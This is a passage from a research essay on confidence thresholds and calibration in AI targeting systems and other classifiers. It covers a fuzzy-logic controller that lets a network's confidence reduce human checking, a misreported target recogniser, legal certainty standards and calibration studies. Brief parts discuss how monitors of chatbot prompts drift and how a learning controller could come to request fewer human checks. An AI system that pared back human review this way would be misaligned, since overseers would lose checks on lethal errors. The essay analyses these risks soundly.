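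*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* examines people searching for undersea threats with the help of automatic cues. They used the cues in a reasonably calibrated way, but at times of day when they were alert, the cues did not help them detect or classify targets. When they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms. This matters if a commander's threshold applies to an operator's stated confidence as well as to a machine's, because the operator's confidence can also drift, even within a single day.

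### From the laboratory to the field

Most participants in these experiments were students, and none risked killing anyone on their own side. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, however, 12 military police soldiers fired live rounds at targets while wearing goggles that reduced their vision to varying degrees. The identification aid on their rifles was either 100% or 60% reliable. Its reliability had a large effect on how many friendly targets they engaged, and the effect varied with how well they could see. It had no significant effect on how many threats they missed. This supports the laboratory finding that an aid's reliability affects friendly fire, but it does not support any particular way of telling soldiers how reliable the aid is.

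The reliability an aid needs to be useful varies from task to task. Earlier reviews had suggested that an aid helps people when it is right more than about 70% of the time and hinders them when it is right less often. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, found that this threshold depended on the vehicle's distance, on whether the aid tended towards misses or false alarms, and on whether the soldier had to find a vehicle or identify its type. Trust changed much less than performance did, so people may not notice when an aid has begun to hurt their performance.

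The base rates also differ. Half of the sonar images contained a mine, while coalition aircraft over Iraq outnumbered enemy missiles by thousands to one. When half the trials contain a target, people get plenty of practice at recognising one, and their aid's alerts are mostly right. The experiments provide little evidence about how an operator who has watched for weeks would judge the first alert that might be real.

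The most important difference for a commander's threshold is that the researchers knew the aid's reliability because they had set it themselves. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues and in the 2024 study, the figure participants received was true for as long as they used it. Knocton and colleagues changed the aid partway, but told one group about each setting and gave the other no figure. None of these experiments left participants with a figure that had become false, which happens when a classifier's calibration drifts.

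In the rifle example, suppose soldiers learn in training that 80% of "unknown" targets are hostile, and they set their criterion accordingly. Then four times as many friends lose their transponders, and the true share falls to 50%. The soldiers still shoot 8% of the friends labelled "unknown", though the right criterion would cut this to 2%. A target that just meets their criterion is now 69% likely to be hostile, down from 90%.

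How quickly people would notice a false label depends on what they learn after each decision. The students in the 2024 experiment found out after every mission whether the aid had been right, so they would have noticed a false label within a few dozen trials. The participants in the mine search got no feedback during the main trials, and a soldier or an air-defence crew may never learn what most of the targets they left alone were.

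## A commander's risk dial connected to a neural network's confidence

In the laboratory experiments, people who knew an aid's reliability had to decide how much to rely on it. A proposal from the US Army War College would give part of that decision to a computer. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff describe a controller that determines how much of the targeting process people have to check. Its inputs are the commander's tolerance for risk, set on a dial, and a neural network's confidence in each target it detects.

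The controller is meant to shorten the queue of possible targets awaiting inspection. In a war between large armies, satellites and software could quickly find thousands of them, far more than analysts could inspect one by one. A commander could turn the dial down in a city full of civilians and up when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops.

At the maximum level of checking, a person verifies the output of every step, from detecting a target to choosing a weapon and looking for friendly forces or civilians nearby. At the minimum level, software does all this alone. At the moderate level, software still does every step, but a person inspects any detection or risk assessment whose confidence falls below a stringent threshold. At all three levels, a person makes the final decision to fire.

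### From two numbers to a level of checking

The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to several categories. A confidence of 80 might count as 85% "high" and 15% "moderate", depending on how the designer defines them.

In the paper's worked example, the dial is at 33, which counts as half low and half moderate, and the network's confidence is 66, which counts as half moderate and half high. These categories combine in four ways, each with its own rule, and each rule has a strength of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A rule has a value of 0 if it calls for minimum checking, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for maximum. The controller averages these values, weighted by strength. A result below 0.25 means minimum checking, a result above 0.75 means maximum, and anything between means moderate.

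Two inputs with three categories each give nine rules, and the paper's text states three of them. The other six values in this table are assumptions that treat the two inputs symmetrically.

| | Low tolerance | Moderate tolerance | High tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 1 (stated) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Moderate confidence | 1 | 0.5 (stated) | 0 |
| High confidence | 0.5 | 0 | 0 (stated) |

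The example uses the four rules at the lower left:

output = 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5

The controller therefore chooses moderate checking. The assumed values don't affect this conclusion as long as higher confidence or higher tolerance never leads to more checking. Under that condition, the output must lie between 0.25 and 0.75.

### The threshold behind the dial

Lowrance and colleagues considered letting commanders adjust the confidence threshold directly, but decided against it because they thought commanders would not find it intuitive to relate the risk they accept to a network's threshold for classifying targets. They are probably right, but the risk dial still depends on a threshold, which is now set in the rule table that an engineer programs.

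The next table shows the thresholds calculated from the rules, using the assumed values and an even blend between categories, with "moderate" peaking at 50 and fading out at about 17 and 83. It also shows the judgement about harms that each setting implies, derived in the same way as the cost formula for firing. Here the choice is whether to inspect a detection, so the calculation assumes that an inspection catches every false detection but delays the attack on every real target.

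| Dial setting | Confidence above which checking falls to the minimum | Harm of passing a false detection, relative to delaying a real target |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | Never | – |
| 40 | 77 | 3.3 times |
| 50 | 67 | 2 times |
| 67 | 50 | Equal |
| 100 | 33 | Half |

A commander who turns the dial from 40 to 50 probably doesn't know that the threshold has dropped by ten points. With the dial at 100, the software would forward a detection with a confidence of 34 without inspection, although about two in three such detections would be false even if the scores were calibrated. Another engineer could assign quite different thresholds to the same dial settings. To know what a setting means, a commander needs a table like this one, worked out from the system's real rules.

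### When the reported confidence is too high

These thresholds mean what they seem to mean only if the network's confidence is a probability. Lowrance and colleagues write that each softmax output "can be interpreted as the probability" that the target is in the image, but the softmax alone does not guarantee this. In a caption, they write more cautiously that the score "can be scaled to resemble" the probability of a correct classification, but they don't explain how to scale the score or test the result. The controller cannot correct a confidence that is too high.

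Suppose the network in the worked example reports 66 but is right only 33% of the time. With the true figure, the controller would output 0.875 and select maximum checking, but it receives 66 and selects moderate checking. The error may do little harm here, because a score of 66 would probably fail the stringent threshold at the moderate level, and a person would still inspect the detection. A higher score is more dangerous because it can also pass that threshold.

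| Dial | Reported confidence | Checking chosen | True accuracy | Checking the true figure would lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 66 | Moderate (0.50) | 33% | Maximum (0.88) |
| 33 | 90 | Moderate (0.25) | 25% | Maximum (0.94) |
| 50 | 90 | Minimum (0.00) | 25% | Maximum (0.88) |

In the last row, the only remaining safeguard is the officer who authorises the attack. Suppose 1,000 detections with a confidence of 90 reach this officer, who approves every real target and rejects nine in ten false ones. If the scores are calibrated, 100 are false and the officer approves ten of them. If only 25% of the detections are real, 750 are false and the officer approves 75, so nearly a quarter of the 325 approved attacks are mistakes.

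The officer may do better than this, because anyone who could see the images and had time to study them would soon stop trusting a network after having to reject two out of three recommendations. But the officer may do worse, since participants in Spain's radar experiment followed an aid more readily when its stated confidence was high. Lowrance and colleagues rely on the officer's final check when they argue that some detections can safely skip earlier checks, so their proposal depends most on the officer when the network is most overconfident.

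They warn that a network's accuracy depends on how closely new images resemble its training images. A network trained on summer pictures of exposed vehicles is likely to make mistakes with half-hidden vehicles in winter. They recommend retraining the network regularly and giving commanders a sense of how it has performed "in similar conditions". Neither of the controller's two inputs reflects this advice, but the design allows for more, and the network's measured accuracy for the current season and sensor would be a useful addition.

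Someone would have to collect the cases for that measurement. The paper suggests storing detections of moderate confidence for review and possible retraining, but this would leave out false detections with high confidence scores. It also suggests that analysts spot-check the sensor feeds without cues from the network, mainly to find targets it has missed. If they also inspected a random sample of the detections scored at 90, they could estimate how often detections with that score are correct.

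Lowrance and colleagues leave testing the controller to future work. They also mention replacing the fuzzy rules with a program that learns from whether people had to correct its earlier decisions. Such a program would count a false detection that nobody noticed as a success, which would push it toward requesting fewer checks.

### The Air Force's "confidently wrong" target recogniser

The table's figures of 90 and 25 come from a real program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer. Air & Space Forces Magazine carried the story in December 2021. An experimental target recogniser had performed well at finding one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. The Air Force then had it look for several missiles in data from a different sensor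 with an almost directly overhead view. According to Simpson, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

This is one official's spoken account, and it omits most of the information needed to judge calibration. The 90% may be the average score the program gave its answers on the new data. If so, its scores were about 65 percentage points too high, and a 90% threshold would have been almost useless. But the 90% may instead be the accuracy the developers had measured with the first sensor. In that case, the program's scores on the new data could have fallen along with its accuracy, and the threshold might have stopped most of the mistakes. Simpson's wording fits the first reading better.

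The 25% is unclear too. If it is the share of detections that were correct, three in four alerts were false. If it is the share of missiles that the program found, it could have missed 75 of 100 missiles without raising any false alarms. The account doesn't give the number of images either, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the low score. Even in a test of only 20 images, a program that was really right 90% of the time would almost never score 25%.

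Simpson blamed the training data. The researcher Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot, told Defense One that a program becomes "brittle" when too much of its data comes from one vantage point. This explains the loss of accuracy but not the high confidence, because a calibrated program would have given lower scores to images it classified less accurately. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test can't show which of them caused the failure.

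A 2026 Air Force Times article retells the story less precisely, describing the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", whereas Defense One described a test of an experimental program. The Air Force Times article also cites Pentagon figures, published by Bloomberg in 2024, on the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform. Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and fewer than 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The current version may well be better. The figures show how much accuracy can depend on the weather, but they don't include the system's confidence scores, so we can't tell whether those fell too.

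According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), every US regional command already uses Maven, and the Pentagon has decided to give it stable long-term funding.

### "Reasonable certainty" as a percentage

Official standards for attacking a target usually express the required certainty in words instead of percentages. American troops in Afghanistan and Iraq had to have "positive identification", which their rules defined as a "reasonable certainty" that the target was a legitimate military one. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that the law sets no fixed level of certainty. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. But states have always attacked despite some doubt, and the negotiators never settled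 how much doubt should rule out an attack.

Governments have filled the gap with different phrases, none of which comes with a number. Britain's manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". For counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, American policy from 2013 required "near certainty", both about the target and that no non-combatants would be hurt. Under a 2023 revision of the US military's law of war manual, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, the test is what the available information indicates when "evaluated in good faith".

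Schmitt and Schauss summarise graded standards that some legal scholars have proposed. Geoffrey Corn borrows four from American law. An attacker would need "reasonable suspicion" to strike what appears to be enemy military equipment or personnel, "probable cause" for objects that normally have a civilian use, a "preponderance" of the evidence for civilians taking part in the fighting, and something like "clear and convincing" proof for unconventional targets far from any battlefield.

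Of these, only preponderance has an agreed numerical meaning, more than 50%. Corn's first two standards are lower, so attacking an apparent enemy tank could be lawful even if it probably isn't one. An officer who turned "reasonable certainty" into a 90% threshold for every target would be far stricter than Corn about the tank, and perhaps too lenient about a suspect far from any war.

Adil Haque starts from a higher minimum, a reasonable belief supported by decisive evidence, and requires more certainty when sparing the target would do less military harm. A reasonable belief might justify attacking an insurgent leader, but attacking a member who does only minor administrative work might require near certainty. This is the same logic as the cost formula, because mistakenly sparing a leader does more harm than mistakenly sparing a clerk.

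Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross also mentions the harm an error would do, but adds urgency and the information available. Urgency and information matter because an attacker can often wait and look again. The firing formula compares only firing with holding fire, so it leaves out the value of waiting. A dial that a commander adjusts to the situation fits all these views of the law better than a fixed threshold would. Schmitt and Schauss express their approach in formulas, but they warn against using them as mechanical calculations and decline to name a threshold.

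There seems to be no published survey of what percentage officers or military lawyers attach to "reasonable certainty". *Def of Estimative Expressions* reports the nearest evidence, a survey of 240 American intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers on the numbers they attach to other expressions of probability. It found satisfactory agreement about "likely" and "probable". But those words only describe how probable something is, while "reasonable certainty" also depends on how serious an error would be.

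The Israel Democracy Institute describes an experiment in which academics and 234 American and Israeli officers judged how much harm to civilians was acceptable in two wartime scenarios. The experts disagreed, and the Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than the American officers. The experiment was about proportionality, not identifying targets, but people who weigh civilian deaths differently would also choose different confidence thresholds.

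"Reasonable certainty" can mean different things. In *Chaplains and the Legitimacy of Drone Warfare*, a survey experiment with US Army chaplains, it refers to the expected harm to civilians. The survey's *Supplemental Information* explains that under a reasonable-certainty standard, commanders approve strikes "based on the likelihood of some civilian casualties". If an engineer asked two officers to express "reasonable certainty" as a number, their numbers might therefore measure different things.

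### How often people are right when they say 90%

When officials do give percentages, these can be as poorly calibrated as a network's scores. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected more than 60,000 judgements from 1,894 security officials of over forty countries, 73% of them active-duty military. They estimated the chances that statements were true, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true about 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time.

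Each official's score was an average squared error, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25. They could tell likely statements from unlikely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of what they knew. A classifier has the same problem when it ranks cases well but gives scores too close to 0 and 1.

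Officials who answered in words such as "likely" showed much the same bias, so replacing percentages with words would not remove it. A randomly chosen group of officials spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence before they began. Their average error was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but they still did worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

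These were quick answers to survey questions, and Friedman presents them as evidence about intuition. More careful work can have the opposite bias. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which Friedman cites, found the analysts underconfident. Friedman's participants weren't identifying targets, so the 57% figure can't be applied to an air-defence crew.

A threshold also differs from an estimate because it states how much certainty to require. An order to "act only above 90%" can't be true or false as a forecast can. Overconfidence matters if the commander chooses the number by remembering how sure people felt in earlier operations. If people who felt 90% sure were right 57% of the time, an order meant to continue the old practice would require far better evidence from a calibrated classifier. By the cost formula, acting at 57% makes sense if a false alarm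 is about 1.3 times as bad as a miss, while a 90% threshold implies that it is nine times as bad.

At the final check, too, an officer who requires 90% certainty before authorising an attack may feel that certain when the evidence justifies much less.

### Confidence scores in current military guidance

In a 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, an officer receives a target recommendation from an allied country's system with "confidence point nine four". The officer has 90 seconds to authorise the strike and no standard procedure for doing so. According to the article, Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 sets out principles but doesn't yet define the standard an officer must apply in this situation.

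It also compares the wording used by Australia's allies. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", British policy "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles "appropriate levels of judgment and care". These phrases describe what people should do, but they set no minimum score and no method for testing it. The American wording may change soon, since Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon would shortly update its main policy on autonomous weapons.

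The Cove suggests procedures that units could try until there is a standard. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and a warning about the origin of the data, and the commander acknowledges each before authorising the strike. In another, staff mark a recommendation if the model has recently changed or if an ally supplied it. These marks would be useful because both circumstances can change what a score means. But a commander who hears "point nine four" would still not know how often detections with that score had been real. The operator could add that figure if somebody had measured it, for instance by saying that 60 of the last 80 such detections had been real.

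The first question the article proposes for the legal officer is whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". Answering it would protect against a badly calibrated score better than reading the score aloud, but it takes time, and the legal officer in the article's scenario has only 30 seconds.

SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* describes Eli Talbert's proposal to hide the system's score until the analyst has recorded an initial judgement, so that the score can't influence it. This would also produce a record of how often the analyst and the system agree at each score. The record could reveal a sudden change in the rate of agreement, although both may be wrong about the same image.

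*Targeting at Machine Speed*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues for restricting the software instead. It describes opaque systems as a liability in targeting and notes that tactical units often lack the labelled data that neural networks need. It recommends that doctrine fix the points at which a person must intervene. Lowrance and colleagues would let the controller set those points for each target, so a misleading score could remove a check that fixed rules would have kept.

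Pfaff, who wrote the War College proposal with two others, returns to trust in military AI in the commentary *From Reliability to Fit* (2026). Pfaff now lists calibration among the grounds for trusting systems that describe current conditions, and cites the paper by Guo and colleagues. Pfaff considers reliability a good enough standard for programs that identify enemy vehicles, because people can in principle check the answers and retrain the program. Most of the commentary concerns systems that write plans or predict an enemy's intentions, for which there may be no right answer to check.

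Somebody has to do that checking for a target classifier and keep the results. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a US Senate committee's bill would take a step towards this by creating a repository of AI system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. To test a 90% threshold, the repository would also have to record correct detections and their scores. Ten failures at a score of 0.9 would be consistent with a calibrated system if there had been 100 detections at that score, but would suggest a serious problem if there had been only 20.

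## How neural-network scores move when the data change

The Air Force's test of its target recogniser changed several conditions at once. Computer scientists have run more controlled tests on public images, where they can change one condition at a time and compare every score with the right answer. In most of these tests, as the images get worse, accuracy falls faster than the scores do, so a larger share of the cases above a threshold are wrong. The effect varies widely in size between networks, and a few recent ones are exceptions.

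### Overconfidence on familiar images

Guo and colleagues began with the easiest case, test images from the same collection as the training images. They trained a five-layer network designed in the 1990s and a 110-layer network to sort small photographs into 100 classes. The larger network was more accurate, but its average score was well above its accuracy, which gave it an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for the older design.

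The researchers then varied one feature of the networks at a time. ECE rose when they made the networks deeper or wider, and when they reduced weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's internal weights small. In one training run, the share of wrong answers on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the scores became less accurate as probabilities. An engineer who keeps the version with the fewest mistakes may therefore keep one with inflated scores.

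Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number fitted on labelled images, cut the larger network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Those labelled images came from the same collection too, so the experiment did not show whether the correction would still work if the data changed.

### Corrupted images and unknown bacteria

Two years later, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained networks on clean images and tested them on images degraded in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. This is a covariate shift, because a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. The table gives the ECE over the 80 corrupted versions of ImageNet, a collection of photographs of a thousand kinds of object. The ensemble averages the scores of ten separately trained networks.

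| Method | ECE that a quarter of corruptions stay below | Median ECE | ECE that a quarter of corruptions exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, raw scores | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling fitted on clean images | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still helped, but far less than on clean ImageNet photographs, where Guo and colleagues had measured an ECE of about 0.02 after applying it. The ensemble stayed much better calibrated. When the researchers randomly replaced some of the categories in a set of advertising clicks, temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 0.097 for the raw scores to 0.113.

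The test closest to a 90% threshold used bacterial DNA. Researchers trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria, then added sequences from 60 other classes to the test. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with a score of at least 0.9 were right. That figure depends on how many unknown bacteria the test contained, since every answer about one of them had to be wrong. The accuracy of an air-defence classifier similarly depends on how many of the objects it meets are of a type missing from its training data, which the crew can't know in advance.

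### Newer networks

The image results in these two studies came from convolutional networks, which pass small filters across an image. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image networks from 16 families, including two newer kinds that work without such filters, the vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer. Both were accurate and well calibrated on clean images, and their ECE grew more slowly than other families' did as corruption increased. Within a family, larger networks tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean images but better calibrated on badly corrupted images. Minderer and colleagues thought that, for the best families, the loss of accuracy would matter more in practice than the loss of calibration.

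Some later networks give scores that are too low, the opposite of the fault Guo and colleagues found. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found this in *Beyond Overconfidence* when they tested three such networks on clean ImageNet photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. A threshold of 0.9 is too strict for a network like ConvNeXt, because many cases that score below it have a better than 90% chance of being right.

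A change in the data usually raises a network's confidence relative to its accuracy. If the network was underconfident, this increase partly cancels its original calibration error. On a newly collected set of ImageNet-style photographs, the ECE of the three newer networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the ECE of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

This improvement is partly luck, and recalibrating the scores beforehand can undo it. For EVA, another of the newer networks, temperature scaling fitted on clean images raised the ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 on the two most severe levels of corruption.

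An engineer also cannot rely on ImageNet results to choose a network for a new field. On four sets of medical images, including X-rays and ultrasound scans, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation.

Researchers still test new repair methods on corrupted data, as Ovadia and colleagues did. *TrustMix* (2026) introduces a method that had the lowest or tied-lowest ECE on the most severe corruptions of three image collections, although the researchers had fitted it only on clean images. Other methods sometimes did better on a different measure of the quality of the probabilities.

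### Satellite and aerial images under cloud

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) used satellite and aerial images, which are closer to target imagery than photographs of dogs are. Their networks sorted the images by type of land cover and scene. They tested 16 encoders, large networks that turn an image into a list of features, and trained a simple classifier on top of each. Some encoders had been trained on satellite or aerial images and others on everyday photographs.

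On clear images in ordinary colour, encoders trained on everyday photographs and those trained on satellite or aerial images both had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.02. When the researchers added heavy simulated cloud, the ECE rose to 0.25 for the encoders trained on photographs and to 0.44 for the others. Training on satellite or aerial images therefore made the scores less reliable under heavy cloud.

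Under the heaviest cloud, a confidence threshold withheld almost no answers, even though only about 15% were right on average. Temperature scaling and ensembles did not solve the problem. A third method roughly halved the expected calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

The failure of ensembles seems to conflict with the results of Ovadia and colleagues. The ensembles here probably failed because their members shared one encoder, which the researchers never retrained. If cloud distorts the encoder's output, the distortion affects every member in the same way.

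Lehmann and colleagues also searched 152 papers that introduced general-purpose models for satellite and aerial images. None reported a calibration measure, and neither did two specialised benchmarks for testing such models on altered images. A buyer therefore couldn't tell from the published results how often predictions scored 0.9 were correct. The search didn't cover military target recognisers or the radar images many of them use, so it doesn't show how often defence laboratories test calibration.

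### Why an unfamiliar image can get a high score

Ovadia and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on images from a different collection that contained no digits. Most of the networks gave many of these images high scores.

A very simple classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose it has learned to tell hostile missile launchers from harmless cars by length alone. It sets the gap between the two logits to 2 × (length in metres − 6). A vehicle 7.1 metres long then has a gap of 2.2 and a score of 0.9 for "launcher". A 12-metre civilian bus, which resembles nothing in the training data, has a gap of 12 and a score above 0.9999. The bus gets a higher score than most launchers because it is farther from the 6-metre dividing line.

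A neural network uses many more features, but its last layer typically also multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. An unfamiliar object that produces a strong value for one of these features can get an extreme score. The training objective doesn't prevent this, because it only penalises wrong scores on the training images.

Cloud and blur can instead remove information without changing the features much. Lehmann and colleagues found that features from encoders trained on satellite or aerial images moved less under corruption than those from the other encoders, but lost just as much of the information needed for the task. If a cloudy image produces nearly the same features as a clear one, the last layer will give it a similarly high score.

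Separately trained networks usually agree on familiar images but may disagree on unfamiliar ones, so averaging their scores can help. If three networks give a vehicle 0.99 for "launcher" and two give it 0.01, the average is about 0.60, well below a 90% threshold.

### A cutoff tuned on one class balance

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) changed only how common each class was, whereas the changes described so far affected the images themselves. They trained networks for 30 medical tasks, on images ranging from X-rays to microscope slides. They then drew test sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error generally rose as the test sets moved away from an even balance.

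For the 24 tasks with two classes, the researchers also tuned a cutoff on balanced data and compared it with the best possible cutoff for each new class mix. The tuned cutoff did not transfer to the new mixes, and the odds correction for a new base rate explains why. If scores are calibrated on balanced data and all mistakes are equally bad, the best cutoff is 0.5. If healthy patients then outnumber sick ones by ten to one, a patient should be classified as sick only when the odds of sickness on the old scale are at least 10 to 1, which is a score of about 0.91.

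Temperature scaling can't make this correction. It divides the gap between the logits by a constant, so a score of 0.5, where the gap is zero, stays at 0.5. Correcting for a new base rate requires adding the same amount to every gap. Godau and colleagues tested a method that does this using the expected share of each class, and calibration error stayed close to zero at every class balance they tried. The method reduced the share of wrong decisions by an average of 25% compared with the raw scores, and it still worked when their estimates of the class shares were slightly off.

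These conditions favoured recalibration, because the researchers changed only the proportion of sick patients, by resampling one set of images. A real hospital with more sick patients may also have different scanners. Even so, many developers seem to skip recalibration, which is a basic step. Of 53 recent papers that used the same medical datasets, only one mentioned it, and about three-quarters gave no method for turning scores into decisions.

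### Thresholds on newly collected data

A threshold can miss its target even when the new data closely resemble the old. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a test of ten networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. For each photograph, the program listed the classes that passed a threshold, which the researchers had set so that the list would include the right class 80% of the time. On two newly collected sets of similar photographs, the lists included the right class only 66% and 64% of the time. Resetting the threshold using labelled photographs from the new sets restored the rate to about 80%.

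A threshold set to give a certain false-positive rate may give a different one if the scores of harmless cases change. This can happen even though the false-positive rate doesn't depend on the base rate or require the score to be a probability. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this with classifiers that screen the prompts people send to chatbots. They set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. On harmless prompts from real users, one classifier flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which of four language models it was monitoring.

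On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of classifier and language model had false-alarm rates above 5%. The curated sample had only 200 prompts, so chance alone could have raised a rate to about 9%, but most rates on the first real collection were higher than that. For the classifier with the 11.6% to 27.2% range, the researchers also set thresholds on equally small samples of real prompts. These produced fewer false alarms, so the difference came mainly from the kind of prompts in the sample. Thresholds set on one collection of real prompts also carried over better to the other, though not perfectly.

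Harmless data can vary just as much between sources. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) repeatedly trained a prompt classifier on a group of datasets, leaving out a different one each time for testing. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of one set of everyday instructions and 17.4% of a set of office emails. A company that tested only on the instructions would expect 4 false alarms per thousand harmless messages, but might get 174 if those messages were office emails.

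### What a badly placed threshold costs

Few studies quantify the harm from these errors. *A Practical Framework for Flaky Failure Triage in Distributed Database Continuous Integration* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does so for automated software tests. A database test failure may be "flaky", meaning that it disappears if the test runs again, or it may come from a lasting fault that a programmer has to find. A classifier scores how likely each failure is to be flaky, and the system reruns the test if the score is at least 0.128.

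This threshold comes from a version of the cost formula. The published thresholds imply that treating a flaky failure as a lasting fault costs 8 units, rerunning a test that will fail again costs 1, and every rerun costs another 0.15. The threshold is therefore 1.15/9, or about 0.128. Zhu and colleagues applied this fixed threshold to raw and recalibrated scores from a simple statistical classifier, mostly on simulated data. The table gives the lowest cost from any of their recalibration methods.

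| Data on which the system used the threshold | Total cost with raw scores | Lowest total cost with recalibrated scores | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later failures | 765.4 | 496.9 | 35% |
| A different workload | 1,224.5 | 839.3 | 31% |
| A newer version of the database | 1,244.9 | 867.9 | 30% |
| An older version of the database | 1,290.5 | 930.5 | 28% |

The costs appear to be totals over test sets of different sizes, so 1,224.5 is not necessarily worse than 765.4. The useful comparison is between raw and recalibrated scores on the same data.

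Rerunning every test would explain the figure of 765.4. The later data should contain 736 failures, a fifth of the 3,680 in the study. If 655 of them were lasting faults, rerunning every test would cost 655 + 736 × 0.15 = 765.4. Several other classifiers, including two small neural networks, had exactly the same raw cost, which would make sense if all their scores passed the threshold too. In that case, the threshold no longer separated the failures at all. Never rerunning a test would have cost 8 for each of the other 81 failures, or 648 in total, so the team would have done better without the classifier.

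This is strong evidence that a threshold derived from costs can fail on raw scores, but weaker evidence of drift. The raw scores had an ECE of about 0.34 on both the later data and the different workload, so they were probably far too high from the start. The change in conditions mattered more for the choice of repair. The method that did best on later data had a cost of 870.5 on the different workload, where the best method had a cost of 839.3.

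### When a low ECE hides a bad threshold

The software study also includes a case where the recalibration method with the lower ECE had the higher cost. On later data, one method had an ECE of 0.006 and a cost of 538.4, while another had an ECE of 0.017 and a cost of 496.9. Both methods keep the failures in the same order, so they differ only in which raw score they convert to 0.128. The gap in cost is equivalent to about five missed flaky failures and could be due to chance, but the ECE values did not indicate which method would do better at the threshold.

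The error at a threshold can be much larger than in this example. Suppose a recogniser scores 10,000 objects. For 9,500 of them, its scores are perfectly calibrated and well below 0.9. The other 500 score about 0.92, but only 62% of them are hostile. The ECE is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, which is lower than the repaired ImageNet networks of Guo and colleagues achieved on clean images. Yet a crew with a 90% threshold would fire only at objects among those 500, and 38% of its shots would be at harmless ones.

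Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.30 in this example. This error is a useful warning, but the worst bin may be far from the threshold or contain only a few cases. A commander would learn more from the number of labelled cases above the threshold and the share of them that were hostile.

ECE also does not show whether scores are too high or too low. ConvNeXt's ECE of 0.094 on clean images came from scores that were too low, but an overconfident network could have the same ECE. A 90% threshold would lead a crew to hold fire too often with ConvNeXt and to fire at harmless aircraft with the overconfident network.

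A comparison between two ECE figures may depend on the number of bins used to calculate them. With more bins, each bin contains fewer cases, so chance differences between scores and outcomes add more to the apparent error. Minderer and colleagues found that this inflates the ECE of inaccurate networks more than that of accurate ones. In one family of networks, whether the more accurate networks looked better or worse calibrated than the others depended only on the number of bins.

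They also compared two networks for a program that can pass its least certain cases to a person at a fixed cost. One network's error rate was eight percentage points lower, and the other's ECE was 0.009 lower. The more accurate network had the lower total cost when the program passed on at most 70% of cases. But this comparison fixed the share of cases to pass on, so it depended only on how well each network ranked them. If the program were instead told to act only on scores above 0.9, the same network would pass on more or fewer cases as its scores moved.

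## A hospital alert threshold before and during the pandemic

People who use a classifier at work seldom know the right answer for every case, unlike researchers who test networks on public images. Armed forces also publish very little about how their systems perform. Hospitals, however, record what happens to patients whether or not an alert goes off, and several have published alert counts and outcomes at a fixed threshold. The best-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs.

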